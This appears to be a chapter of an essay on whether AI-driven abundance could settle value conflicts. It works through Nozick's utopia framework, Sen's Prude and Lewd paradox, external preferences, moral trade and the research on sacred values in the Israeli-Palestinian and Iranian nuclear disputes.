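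### Children and made-to-order citizens

Nozick's contract can't help people who were born in a community and never signed anything. If Chloe's followers raise a girl who has never heard of other communities, or who believes that leaving will damn her soul, a free ticket would be little use to her. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* adds that an isolated upbringing could leave children unable to cope anywhere else. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he noted that parents might not want them to know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he left the problem unsolved.

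Alexander's UniGov sends a teacher to give every child a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and directions to the nearest UniGov representative. This is probably the least bad answer, but it makes UniGov the one outsider whose ideas a community can't keep out. Parents will also disagree about what the syllabus should say, such as whether it should present hell as a fact or as something some people believe.

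Some of these questions are easier to vote on than the fate of the valley was. Suppose Ana thinks children should be free to leave home for another community at 12, Ben says 16 and Chloe says 21, and each prefers ages closer to their own choice. Ben and Chloe prefer 16 to 12, and Ana and Ben prefer 16 to 21, so 16 wins without any cycle. But Chloe still has to live under a rule she opposes, and it could shrink her community a great deal. If couples there raise four children each and half of them leave, the population stays the same. If a lower age or a better class raises the proportion who leave to 60%, each generation is a fifth smaller than the last, and after five generations only a third of the community remains.

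New kinds of minds make the problem harder. Nozick pointed out that the creator of an imaginary world could fill it with people who want nothing more than to live there, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would never leave, so their world would count as stable. He ruled this out by forbidding creators to design people in ways they know will produce this wish. Ramsahoye warns that real states might one day manufacture citizens whose values fit the state.

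A common rule could ban this, but most parents also try to raise children who will like the life prepared for them. The rule might instead require that a new mind be able to change its values after learning about the alternatives. A skilled designer could still build a mind that could change its values but predictably won't.

### One Earth

Alexander's islands were empty, but Ramsahoye notes that existing states own the vast majority of the world's land. That land could be divided among many small societies. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, including deserts and ice, so an equal division among eight billion people would give a community of 10,000 a square nearly 14 kilometres across. But today's large landowners would lose land, so the division would not be a Pareto improvement. If they keep their land, everyone else has to buy from them, and the price will rise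 with the buyers' wealth, as it did for the beach houses.

Artificial habitats and simulations would help groups that are willing to live anywhere, but not two groups that want the same holy site. *Mapping Positive Visions* says that the standard answer is a lottery, but that nobody has explained how to set one up or enforce it. The survey also describes a proposal called "Stratified Utopia", which reserves the Earth and its surroundings for things like family life and sacred sites, and leaves distant galaxies to people with larger ambitions. This is sensible, but it would not settle a dispute between groups that want the same place on Earth.

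### Neighbours who disagree

Many people may not want to live only among those who share their values. A woman may love both her religious parents and her atheist husband, or prefer a big city because it contains people unlike her. Bader points out that Nozick's framework doesn't value diversity for its own sake, so people could all choose to live together in one mixed society. They would then have to agree on how to run it.

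Nozick faced this problem with public streets. He asked whether a majority may ban nudity there because they find it offensive, and whether they may also ban racially mixed couples from holding hands. If offence is reason enough for a ban, he saw no obvious way to stop the majority from making everyone wear a badge to prove that they have given to charity. One solution is to make every public place private, with an owner who sets the rules, but that would abolish much of what people like about cities. Nozick admitted that he did not see his way clearly through these issues and raised them "only to leave them".

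He also considered people who want all of humanity to work together toward a common goal, as a basketball team does. Under his framework, they may recruit anyone who is willing. Volunteers may be enough for some of them, but a separate society, however large or rich, can't satisfy those who want everyone to take part.

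## What if people care about how others live?

Wanting all of humanity to take part is an extreme case of an external preference, a preference about how other people live or what they receive, not about one's own life. Such preferences are common. A vegetarian may want her neighbours to give up meat, and a father may want his grown-up daughter to keep the faith. Becoming richer would not give either of them what they want. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1970), shows that external preferences can also bring unanimous agreement, on which the argument from abundance relies, into conflict with personal freedom.

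### One book and two readers

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude finds the book disgusting, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like even more to see Prude read it and be uncomfortable.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
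| Second choice | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Last choice | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal would let Lewd choose between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", and Lewd would rather read, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude gets to choose between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", and he would rather not read, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so anyone who respects unanimity must rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". The three judgements form a cycle, like the majorities in the valley. Whichever option an AI picked for the two men, it would violate either somebody's freedom or their unanimous wish.

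Sen proved that this is a general problem. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, no rule can accept every possible set of rankings, avoid cycles, follow unanimous preferences and also give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options. That freedom can be as small as choosing whether to sleep on one's back or belly, Sen's own example of something a nosy majority should leave alone.

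Moving the book from Lewd to Prude is a Pareto improvement, yet a rule that lets people choose their own reading would oppose it. In the valley, every remotely sensible rule endorsed a Pareto improvement, but this case suggests that a sensible rule can oppose one. Sen concluded that unanimous preferences should not always prevail.

More copies of the book would not help. With a thousand extra, both men could read it at once, which adds a fourth outcome. The scores below show only the order of each man's preferences.

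| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 4 | 1 |
| Only Prude reads | 3 | 3 |
| Only Lewd reads | 2 | 2 |
| Both read | 1 | 4 |

Lewd is better off reading and Prude is better off not reading, whatever the other does. So only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. They already had enough books. Each wants control over the other's reading, which printing more books can't provide.

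According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of Sen think he misdescribed rights. On one such view, a right lets you do something but doesn't affect how society should rank the results. If we read the table of four outcomes this way, the contradiction goes away because each man does as he likes, but they still end up with an outcome that both like less than another.

The difficulty would also go away if people were more tolerant. If even one of the two men cared more about leaving the other alone than about what the other reads, they would no longer both want the swap. But this is the kind of change of heart that Hume and Marx needed and that Drexler hoped to do without.

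### Objections from outside

Many serious disputes have the same form as a quarrel over a novel. Suppose Ben's new society raises cattle in cramped sheds, and Ana, in her own valley, can't bear to think of it. Nozick answered Sen that people exercise their rights first, and society then chooses among the options that remain. On that view, Ana should leave Ben's society alone. She would reply that the sheds are no more Ben's private affair than a beating would be, because someone else is being hurt.

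Digital minds make this harder to settle. Forethought points out that people could design such minds never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad for them. If Ben truthfully reported that everyone in his society was content, Ana could answer that he had built them to be content. If Ben became a thousand times richer, he could run a thousand times as many of these minds, so abundance would give Ana more to object to.

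Her objection might also be the only one anybody makes. Forethought argues that much of the past progress against cruelty and discrimination happened because the victims argued, marched and went on strike. Chickens can't protest and contented servants wouldn't want to, so if outsiders kept their opinions to themselves, some victims would have nobody to speak for them.

Forethought also expects moral differences to widen as people get richer. At present almost everyone values health and wealth, partly because these are useful whatever one's aims, so people with different aims have few reasons to quarrel while they work on problems like curing malaria. Once people have as much health and wealth as they can use, they will turn to the aims themselves, which may have little in common. For example, a society devoted to pleasure might end up in uniform bliss, with people hardly wanting anything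 in particular. A society that valued the fulfilment of wishes might be horrified by this.

The opposite danger arises when the outsiders are a majority who object to a minority's way of life. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which most citizens are so prejudiced that they hate even knowing that a certain minority is there. Suppose expulsion would lower the scores of 100 people by 1,000 points each and raise the score of each member of the majority by one point. An AI that added up scores would expel the minority if the majority numbered more than 100,000. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to such cases that nobody's hatred is really strong enough to outweigh the harm to the minority. Chang answers that even a mild dislike would outweigh it if enough people shared it.

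Requiring unanimity protects this minority if they are free to worship today. But if the law already forbids their worship, lifting the ban would upset the majority, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

### Leaving some preferences out

One response is to stop counting preferences of this kind. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Chang examines at length, distinguished personal preferences about the goods and opportunities one enjoys oneself from external preferences about what others should get. A white applicant to a law school might favour excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin thought a calculation meant to treat people as equals should ignore external preferences. Otherwise a person's chance of getting what he wants would depend partly on how much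 other people like him.

Dworkin said that including such preferences is a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out is undercounting, since it ignores something that some people care about a great deal. Chang thinks Hart has a point, because including external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin's better argument was that a Nazi wants the wishes of Jews to count for less, and nobody can weigh all wishes equally while also giving weight to the wish that they be weighed unequally. But as Chang notes, this reasoning would exclude every political ideal that competes with utilitarianism, including Rawls's, even though Rawls's ideal doesn't express contempt.

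The economist John Harsanyi originally proposed ignoring a narrower set of preferences, those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that morality rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person, however great, doesn't oblige me to help him hurt another. In Harsanyi's view, a malicious man still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

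This is attractive, but it requires someone to judge people's motives, and people can have the same ranking for very different reasons. In Chang's account, Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort, which is malice. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's retelling, quoted in Holbo's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd hopes that Prude will come to like pornography, and Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Both men might claim to be acting out of kindness. So Harsanyi's test could exclude Lewd's wish in one version and keep it in the other, although the rankings are identical. An official who applied the test to religious missionaries would have to decide whether they were saving souls or bullying people, which would be hard to do without taking a position on whether souls need saving.

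Dworkin's wider exclusion, which Harsanyi later accepted, leaves out kind preferences about others as well, so there is no need to inquire into motives. But Ana's concern for the cattle then counts for no more than Prude's concern about Lewd's reading. This does little harm if the AI already gives full weight to the cattle's own suffering. If it doesn't, or if the victims are digital servants who report that they are happy, the exclusion removes the last objection to their treatment. Whether Ana is meddling or pointing out a real wrong depends on whether cattle and digital servants matter morally, which is one of the questions people hoped abundance would spare them from answering.

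The argument from abundance would be much easier to make if it left out external preferences, which are preferences about how other people live. Separate, wealthy societies could then satisfy almost everyone's preferences about their own lives. But Ana would be worse off by her own standards, and she would learn that the AI had counted her as better off.

As a compromise, Chang would count external preferences when everybody favours a change, and ignore them when the change would leave somebody worse off. The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell find this sort of rule odd, because everyone's moral feelings count in favour of a new law if one person gains a penny from it, but not if he loses a penny. Chang replies that the difference matters, because only in the second case must someone sacrifice something for other people's opinions about how he should live. Under his rule, Prude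 and Lewd may swap, but Ana can stop Ben's cattle farming only if Ben agrees.

### Letting people bargain

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that Prude and Lewd should be able to trade their rights by signing a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Each voluntarily gives up control over his own reading in return for something he wants more. Chang and other defenders of this solution argue that the freedom to make contracts is itself one of the main liberal freedoms. Holbo also sees nothing illiberal in the result, since in his view liberalism has always allowed people to make fools of themselves.

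Sen replied that the contract would be hard to enforce, since Lewd can't be sure that Prude will read the book once he has it. Prude, in turn, can't be sure that Lewd won't read it, and abundance makes this problem worse. Lewd can't cheat while Prude holds the only copy, but if there are a thousand copies, Lewd can pick one up whenever he likes. In the comments on Holbo's post, one reader pointed out that if Lewd reads the book a week later, the state must fine him, and if he refuses to pay, it must send him to prison. Another reader thought the story made sense only as an agreement between friends, and that no liberal state would get involved in such a contract. A superintelligence could check who was reading what, but both men would have to live under surveillance for as long as the contract lasted.

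Chang regards this as a practical difficulty that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good if it could happen. Sen also replies that Lewd may turn the deal down, even though he would enjoy the result, if he thinks people should read what they like and let others do the same. Chang accepts this, but says that Lewd then doesn't prefer the deal, all things considered, so he gives up no Pareto improvement by refusing it. Sen could still say that both men had given up some happiness. The dispute is partly about whether "better off" means happier or closer to what one would choose.

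Chang also considers a bystander who disapproves of the contract. He sees no reason to count Prude's and Lewd's feelings about each other but ignore the bystander's feelings about them both. If the bystander's feelings count, the trade is not a Pareto improvement. The law can still let the two men go ahead, but unanimity becomes much harder to reach once external preferences count. If one person in a million dislikes a bargain, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 objectors.

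In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc tested how willing real opponents are to make such deals. He used a version of Ord's example of moral trade, in which Rebecca and Christopher sent their money to Oxfam. In the first of two surveys in 2024, he asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and that a stranger was about to give $100 to the opposing one. He then asked whether they would agree that both should give to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. Among people who considered a deal between a Democrat and a Republican, 86% accepted, compared with 73% of those who considered a deal between a supporter and an opponent of abortion rights.

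Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing. He ran a second survey in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 in total), and replaced the choice of charities with the conservation of public parks. Even so, 83% accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. Describing the other person as strongly committed rather than moderate made almost no difference.

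In the partisan deal, 27% said their main reason for hesitating was that Taylor might not keep his or her word, and 18% gave a reason of principle, such as that people shouldn't make deals over moral beliefs. In the abortion deal, distrust fell to 23% and reasons of principle rose to 29%. Better enforcement could reduce the distrust but not the objections of principle. People were less willing to accept a deal when reminded that members of Congress trade votes, though Pelc had expected the reminder to make the idea seem normal.

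These results are encouraging, but nobody paid any money, and the deal requires very little, since each side remains as free as before to campaign, vote and live as it likes. Nobody had to accept an abortion law they thought wicked or give up an abortion they wanted. Prude and Lewd, by contrast, trade in conduct, which is much closer to what Ana wants from Ben. A 73% majority is also well short of unanimity. That doesn't matter for voluntary deals, because the willing can pair off and leave the rest alone, but it does matter for a law, which applies to everybody.

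### Paying people who already have plenty

Ana could also try to pay Ben to close his sheds. Pelc gives a real example, the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich donors pay Brazil to clear less rainforest. He expects such deals to become more attractive as countries grow richer. Each additional material good adds less to people's well-being, so a rich society may be willing to give up some material gains to bring other countries' conduct closer to its values.

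This is plausible for the buyer. But the seller has to want the money, and Brazil wants it because it is poorer than Norway. If abundance reached both countries, Brazil would have far less reason to accept, even though Norway could offer far more.

The utility curves used for Drexler's two parties show how large this effect can be. Suppose Ben's utility from wealth is −1/*c*, where *c* is the amount he holds, and that he has 0.5 units today and 500 after thousandfold growth. Abundance raises his utility from −2 to −0.002, a gain of 1.998. Since −1/*c* can never rise above zero, no amount of further wealth could add more than 0.002. Now suppose that giving up cattle would lower his utility by 0.01, because ranching is his family's way of life and nothing he can buy replaces it. That loss is about a two-hundredth of what he gained from abundance.

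| Ben's holdings | Most that further wealth could add | Payment that makes up for a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5% of his holdings |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5% of his holdings |
| 50 | 0.02 | 100% of his holdings |
| 500 | 0.002 | No payment is enough |

Today Ana could buy him out for a trifling sum. Once he has more than 100 units, she couldn't do it with a galaxy.

This exposes a tension in the argument from abundance, because someone who won't take risks for more wealth won't make sacrifices for it either. The sooner people's wants are satisfied, the easier it is to share out resources, but the harder it is to use resources to settle their other disputes. Someone with a linear value may fight over every star, but he will also give up a good deal for more of them.

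With logarithmic utility the problem is milder, since making up for a loss of 0.01 always takes about 1% of Ben's holdings, however rich he is. But for any elasticity above 1, the utility that wealth can add has a ceiling, so no payment can make up for a large enough loss. The estimates that seemed to strengthen Drexler's case, 1.5 and 3, are both above 1. New products of the kind Trammell describes would help if they kept raising the ceiling. A substitute that Ben really accepted, such as lifelike robot cattle, would also help. The calculation also assumes that ranching matters as much to Ben when he is rich as it does now, but his attachment may fade, or it may grow if he has nothing else left to want.

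People who no longer want money can still agree to change their behavior in exchange for others changing theirs. Prude and Lewd need no money for their swap. But without money, two people can trade this way only if each does something the other minds. If Ana objects to Ben's cattle, Ben objects to Chloe's bells and Chloe objects to Ana's wolves, no two of them can make a deal, though all three could agree to stop together. A superintelligence would be good at finding such chains, even among millions of people. However, someone whose way of life bothers nobody would have nothing to offer, and might be tempted to start doing something others dislike in order to trade it away.

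### Settling it before the money arrives

Money would still be powerful just before people become rich. Ben stands to gain 1.998 from abundance. If he had to give up cattle to get it, he would agree at once, even if ranching were worth a hundred times as much to him. A general settlement could work the same way, with everyone getting 500 units and accepting a list of concessions. Ana might have to put up with some farming, Ben with strict rules on cruelty, and the majority with the minority's worship. This fits Drexler's advice to draft agreements early, and it turns his single large step into a way of offering wealth in exchange for tolerance.

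But such a condition works only if someone can withhold abundance from people who refuse the condition. If Ben expects to become rich anyway, the offer gives him nothing. If he doesn't, because one state or company controls the technology, he is choosing between his way of life and, perhaps, a cure for his daughter. He will sign, but his signature mostly shows that he wants the cure. He gains 1.988 compared with the present, but only loses compared with a world where he receives the same wealth without conditions.

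The poorest people would be under the most pressure, as Dora was when she bargained early with Emil. A woman who has 0.05 units today, a tenth of what Ben has, would gain 19.998 from receiving 500. In exchange, she would accept a loss ten times as large as the largest Ben would accept. If people bargained over the list, she would give up her values for the least wealth, though nothing suggests that she holds them less sincerely.

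The method also does not favour tolerance. A majority that controlled the technology could offer members of a religious minority 500 units each to stop worshipping. If worship is worth 1.5 to each believer, each would still be 0.498 better off than today. The majority would be pleased too, so the ban would be a Pareto improvement, and everyone would agree to it.

The believers would then be rich and have a reason to break the agreement. Ordinary fines would not stop them, because losing money matters as little to them as gaining it. A fine would have to take nearly 99.9% of what they owned to outweigh the 1.5 they would gain by worshipping again. The settlement would hold only as long as some authority could punish worship by making people almost as poor as they are today.

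## Can abundance compensate people for sacred values?

The believers who sold their worship for 500 units each had put a price on it. Many real believers would refuse to, and might be offended to be asked. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material goods. In *Protected Values*, the psychologists Baron and Spranca (1997) call this a protected value and trace it to rules about how to act. They propose that people with such a rule care about taking part in a forbidden transaction, and not only about its consequences. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe someone who holds forests sacred. He won't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if his purchase wouldn't affect any trees, and he tends to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

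The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people respond to such trade-offs with moral outrage and with "cleansing", meaning they act to reaffirm the value. In one of the study's stories, a hospital director decides whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy.

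### A ranking that money can't change

Suppose Chloe has a hilltop chapel that she holds sacred. She prefers any outcome in which the chapel stands to any in which it doesn't, however wealthy she would be in each. She compares outcomes by her wealth only when the chapel stands in both or in neither. Economists call this a lexicographic ranking because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter.

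| Chloe's ranking | Chapel (*s*) | Wealth (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1,000 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Worst | 0 | 1 |

If Ben replaced the chapel with a town, Chloe would move from one of the top two rows to one of the bottom two. She would consider herself worse off however much he paid her, so the change can't be a Pareto improvement. Ana could have bought Ben out of ranching cheaply while he was poor, but Chloe won't sell, however rich or poor she is.

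Abundance still helps Chloe if the chapel stays standing, since it moves her from the second row to the first. But if Ben's grandfather pulled the chapel down years ago, she starts in the worst row, and growth alone can move her only to the third. She is glad of the money but would give up all of it to have the chapel back.

Chloe behaves as if the chapel had infinite utility, but Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues question whether that idea is coherent. If losing the chapel were infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion risk of losing it would be infinitely bad too, and Chloe could never light a candle inside in case it started a fire. But she can rank the chapel above any amount of wealth without valuing it infinitely. Suppose the chapel is worth 2 points to her, and all the wealth in the universe could add at most 1. No amount of wealth would make up for losing the chapel, but if growth would add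 half a point, she should accept up to a 25% risk of losing it in exchange.

These numbers weaken Drexler's argument when the chapel is already gone. Suppose Chloe can accept her share of the growth peacefully or fight for the hill and lose the growth if she fails. Peace is worth 0.5 to her and victory 2.5, so she should fight if her chance of winning is above 20%. Drexler's A, who wanted only more wealth, needed a 92% chance.

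### Offering money for holy land

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how people in a real conflict respond to such offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any trade over the issue, however much their people would gain. The absolutists included the 46% of settlers who would never give up part of the Land of Israel and the roughly 80% of refugees who would never give up the right to return to their families' former homes in Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right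 of return.

Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise. The second added a material benefit, and the third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two experiments with different wording, and the table shows one for each group.

| | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
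|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

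The material benefit made people who were not absolutists oppose the deal less, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The symbolic concession instead cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by almost half, and the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. The odds that refugees said they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack also fell by almost half. The concessions did not raise people's confidence that anyone would carry out the deal, so they don't seem to have worked by making peace look more likely.

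Some of the experiments offered a benefit other than money. Settlers in one version read that they would live "in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism", and refugees read a similar promise. These promises are close to the one in the argument from abundance, and they also backfired among absolutists.

But the sums were tiny by the standards of that argument. A billion dollars a year was about $140 per Israeli, which may seem more insulting than generous. Nobody has offered settlers a thousandfold income and a cure for ageing. The deals were also hypothetical, and the evidence that the concession reduced settlers' support for violence was statistically weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a predicted effect. More importantly, the experiments tested payment for giving up a sacred value, so they don't suggest that people would resent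 wealth that came with no conditions. They do count against a general settlement in which people must accept a list of concessions before they get rich, because some people would see the condition as an attempt to buy them.

### Iran and later evidence

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, repeated the test on a newer issue and added threats. They recruited 1,418 Iranians online, 56% of them living in Iran, and asked about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Some participants read only about the deal, while others also read either that the United Nations would give Iran $40 billion or that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. For 14% of participants, no benefit could justify stopping the programme. In this group, money and threats both lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger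 that people expected it to cause. Neither made a difference to the other 86%.

A second experiment asked 579 people about nuclear weapons instead. Of these, 75 (13%) held the weapons programme sacred, but the offers and threats had no significant effect on them. The researchers suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with national sovereignty and religion. They may be right, but 75 people is a small group, and a direct comparison didn't establish that the results of the two experiments differed.

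In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. But the agreement let it continue to enrich uranium, so its leaders could say they had kept what they called an inalienable right. Material pressure seems to have worked better when they didn't have to give up the whole programme.

Most of the follow-up work comes from the same circle of researchers, who also studied disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia and the Babri Mosque in India. No independent team seems to have exactly repeated the 2007 experiment, which is a serious gap for such a well-known result. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review that draws on this research, still holds that attempts to buy off committed fighters "could well backfire".

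Opinion polls look more encouraging for material incentives. In July 2024, during the war in Gaza, only 34% of Palestinians and 25% of Israeli Jews supported a detailed two-state agreement, according to the *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University. Adding a benefit for one's own side raised support to as much as 55% among Palestinians and 60% among Israeli Jews. When each side also had to give something, the most effective pair of terms for Palestinians was a practical one that let Palestinian labourers work in Israel, which raised Palestinian support to 54%.

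This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the poll didn't separate absolutists from everyone else. Average support can rise while a minority becomes angrier. Higher average support might be enough for a democratic government, but a Pareto improvement can't leave that minority worse off. Even Drexler's looser standard, which allows only a very few people to be worse off, would be hard to meet if one person in seven felt this way. In the Iranian sample, those who held nuclear energy sacred tended to be closer to the regime, which probably gives their objections extra weight.

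### One hill and two faiths

A conflict is especially hard to settle if two groups hold the same thing sacred and neither will share it. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon doubted that many wars happen because states can't divide what they both want, since one side can usually keep it and compensate the other. But holy places may be an exception, because the loser refuses compensation. Ron Hassner, another political scientist, argued in 2003 that believers see a holy place as a single whole with fixed boundaries and no substitute.

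Hassner's chapter *What Is Sacred Space?*, from his 2009 book *War on Sacred Grounds*, includes a photograph of an ancient stone circle in Wyoming. Native American worshippers have attached prayer ties to the ropes around it, and a Christian visitor has put a Bible inside. The visitor presumably wanted the Bible in that particular circle, even though other land was available.

Jews revere the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as the site of their ancient temples, and Muslims revere the same platform as the Haram al-Sharif, where the al-Aqsa mosque stands. Breger (2021) writes that many people on both sides think they have nothing unless they control a place absolutely. Some religious people feel that the ground stops being sacred if the other side sets foot on it. For them, a right to visit or control of half the platform would be worth little.

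A superintelligence could presumably build an exact copy of Jerusalem, or give each faith a virtual one. This would satisfy people who want to see the city, and perhaps some who want a beautiful place to pray. Medieval Christians who couldn't make the journey built imitations of the Church of the Holy Sepulchre, including one in Bologna, and worshipped in them. But the imitations didn't stop pilgrims, or crusaders, from going to Jerusalem. To someone who believes that God chose a particular rock, even a perfect copy is a different rock. The AI could find out how good a substitute the copy is by asking each faith to take it and leave the original to the other. If both refuse, the copy hasn't settled their conflict over the original.

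Another problem with a virtual city is that a believer who had the whole Mount to himself there would know that the other side was still praying on the real one. He may mind that as much as not being there himself, in which case his sacred value is also a preference about how other people live. Hiding from him that the city was simulated would help no more than it did with Ana's simulated brother.

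Still, people do sometimes share seemingly indivisible places. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on research into how people come to see land as sacred, and is more optimistic about such disputes than Hassner. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims both revere the Cave of the Patriarchs, where they use separate halls, and each group has the whole building for ten days a year. Although this arrangement began after a massacre there and soldiers guard it, it shows that a building is indivisible because of people's beliefs about it rather than its physical structure, and that people can live with a division they would never have chosen.

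### Values that bend

Baron, who helped introduce the idea of protected values, ran seven small experiments with Leshner on how easily people give them up. The participants were mostly American students and internet users, and the topics included child labour, old-growth forests and dolphins killed by tuna fishing. In one experiment, people were asked to think of a benefit great enough to justify something they had just ruled out. The share of values they treated as absolute then fell from 48% to 34%, but it didn't fall for values they hadn't been asked to reconsider.

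People also refused less often when the risk was small. In another experiment, people considered genetically engineered wheat that might kill some of those who ate it or wipe out wild species, but might also halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Even when they said they could accept no harm, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 8% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten. Baron and Leshner point out that accepting a small risk but never a large one is inconsistent unless the value of the benefit has a maximum. Chloe's chapel is such a case, so she may be consistent when she accepts a slight risk to it and still refuses every offer to buy it.

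They conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They note that negotiators often pretend to hold such values as a ploy, but they think other people are sincere and haven't thought of the exceptions. This is convincing about tuna and wheat, but less so about land that people's relatives have died for, since a settler or refugee has probably heard the counterexamples and had years to consider them.

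The exceptions people came up with suggest that offering them more of what they hold sacred would be a better use of wealth than bribing them. In 51 cases, someone called a value absolute and then looked for an exception. In 20 of these, they would trade like for like, such as one species for several others. They named a different kind of benefit in only 9, and found no exception in 18. Earlier questions about saving one species at the expense of another may have prompted some of the like-for-like answers. But another of the experiments also found that people can trade one sacred value for another. Participants imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes they considered untouchable, and in 66% of cases they didn't think that cutting either would be immoral.

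Abundance could therefore help by providing more of what people hold sacred. Someone who refuses to sell a forest for a billion dollars might give it up to save a forest ten times larger, and a superintelligence might be able to save both. It could also use money to save lives. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade-off they would otherwise find outrageous if it is presented as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. "Land for dollars" is a taboo trade-off, but "land for the lives of children" may be a tragic one. Unfortunately, the promise of a life without war or terrorism was very similar to this second offer, and it made the absolutists among the settlers and refugees angrier. Perhaps they saw it as blackmail, or perhaps the word "prosperity" put them off.

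It also matters how the rewording changes someone's mind. A person who is reminded that she values children's lives more than a forest understands her own values better and can give real consent. But if a government buries the same choice on page 400 of a budget, the people who would object don't know about it. They are still worse off by their own standards, so hiding the trade-off doesn't make it a Pareto improvement. A superintelligence could be very good at both kinds of rewording, and it might be hard to tell from the signatures on an agreement which kind it had used.

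Another difficulty is that abundance mainly offers gains. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) found that some people are more willing to sacrifice their values to prevent a loss than to secure a gain. Threatening to take away wealth people already have might therefore move them more than promising them new wealth. But among Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred, threatening sanctions was no more effective than offering money.

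### What a mediator could offer

Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948" and then the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. Neither man asked for money. Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017) likewise found that recognition of each side's national claims was one of the most effective incentives for both ordinary Israelis and ordinary Palestinians.

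Such words may be very hard to say, even though printing them costs nothing. In one of the 2007 experiments, the compromise that outraged Palestinian students was recognition of the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel. One side may need an apology that the other side would see as an unforgivable betrayal of its own cause. Neither side wants to speak first, in case the other then stays silent.

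A good mediator can help with this in ways that wealth can't. She can ask each side in private what it needs to hear and what it could bear to say, then look for a statement from each that would satisfy the other. She can arrange for both to speak on the same day. She may also find that one side needs the other to acknowledge its suffering, which the other can do without conceding who was right. A superintelligence could do this with millions of people instead of a few leaders and try out thousands of wordings, provided both sides trusted it not to repeat what they said.

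Appeals from people's own side might also work better than offers from their enemies. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied supporters of a group associated with al-Qaeda. They became less willing to fight and die for a cause after learning that their peers were less willing than they were. The effect was as strong for sacred values as for others, although the information caused more outrage when the value was sacred. A religious leader who tells his followers that their faith permits them to share a shrine may therefore achieve more than any outside payment, but only if he believes it or has his own reasons to say it.

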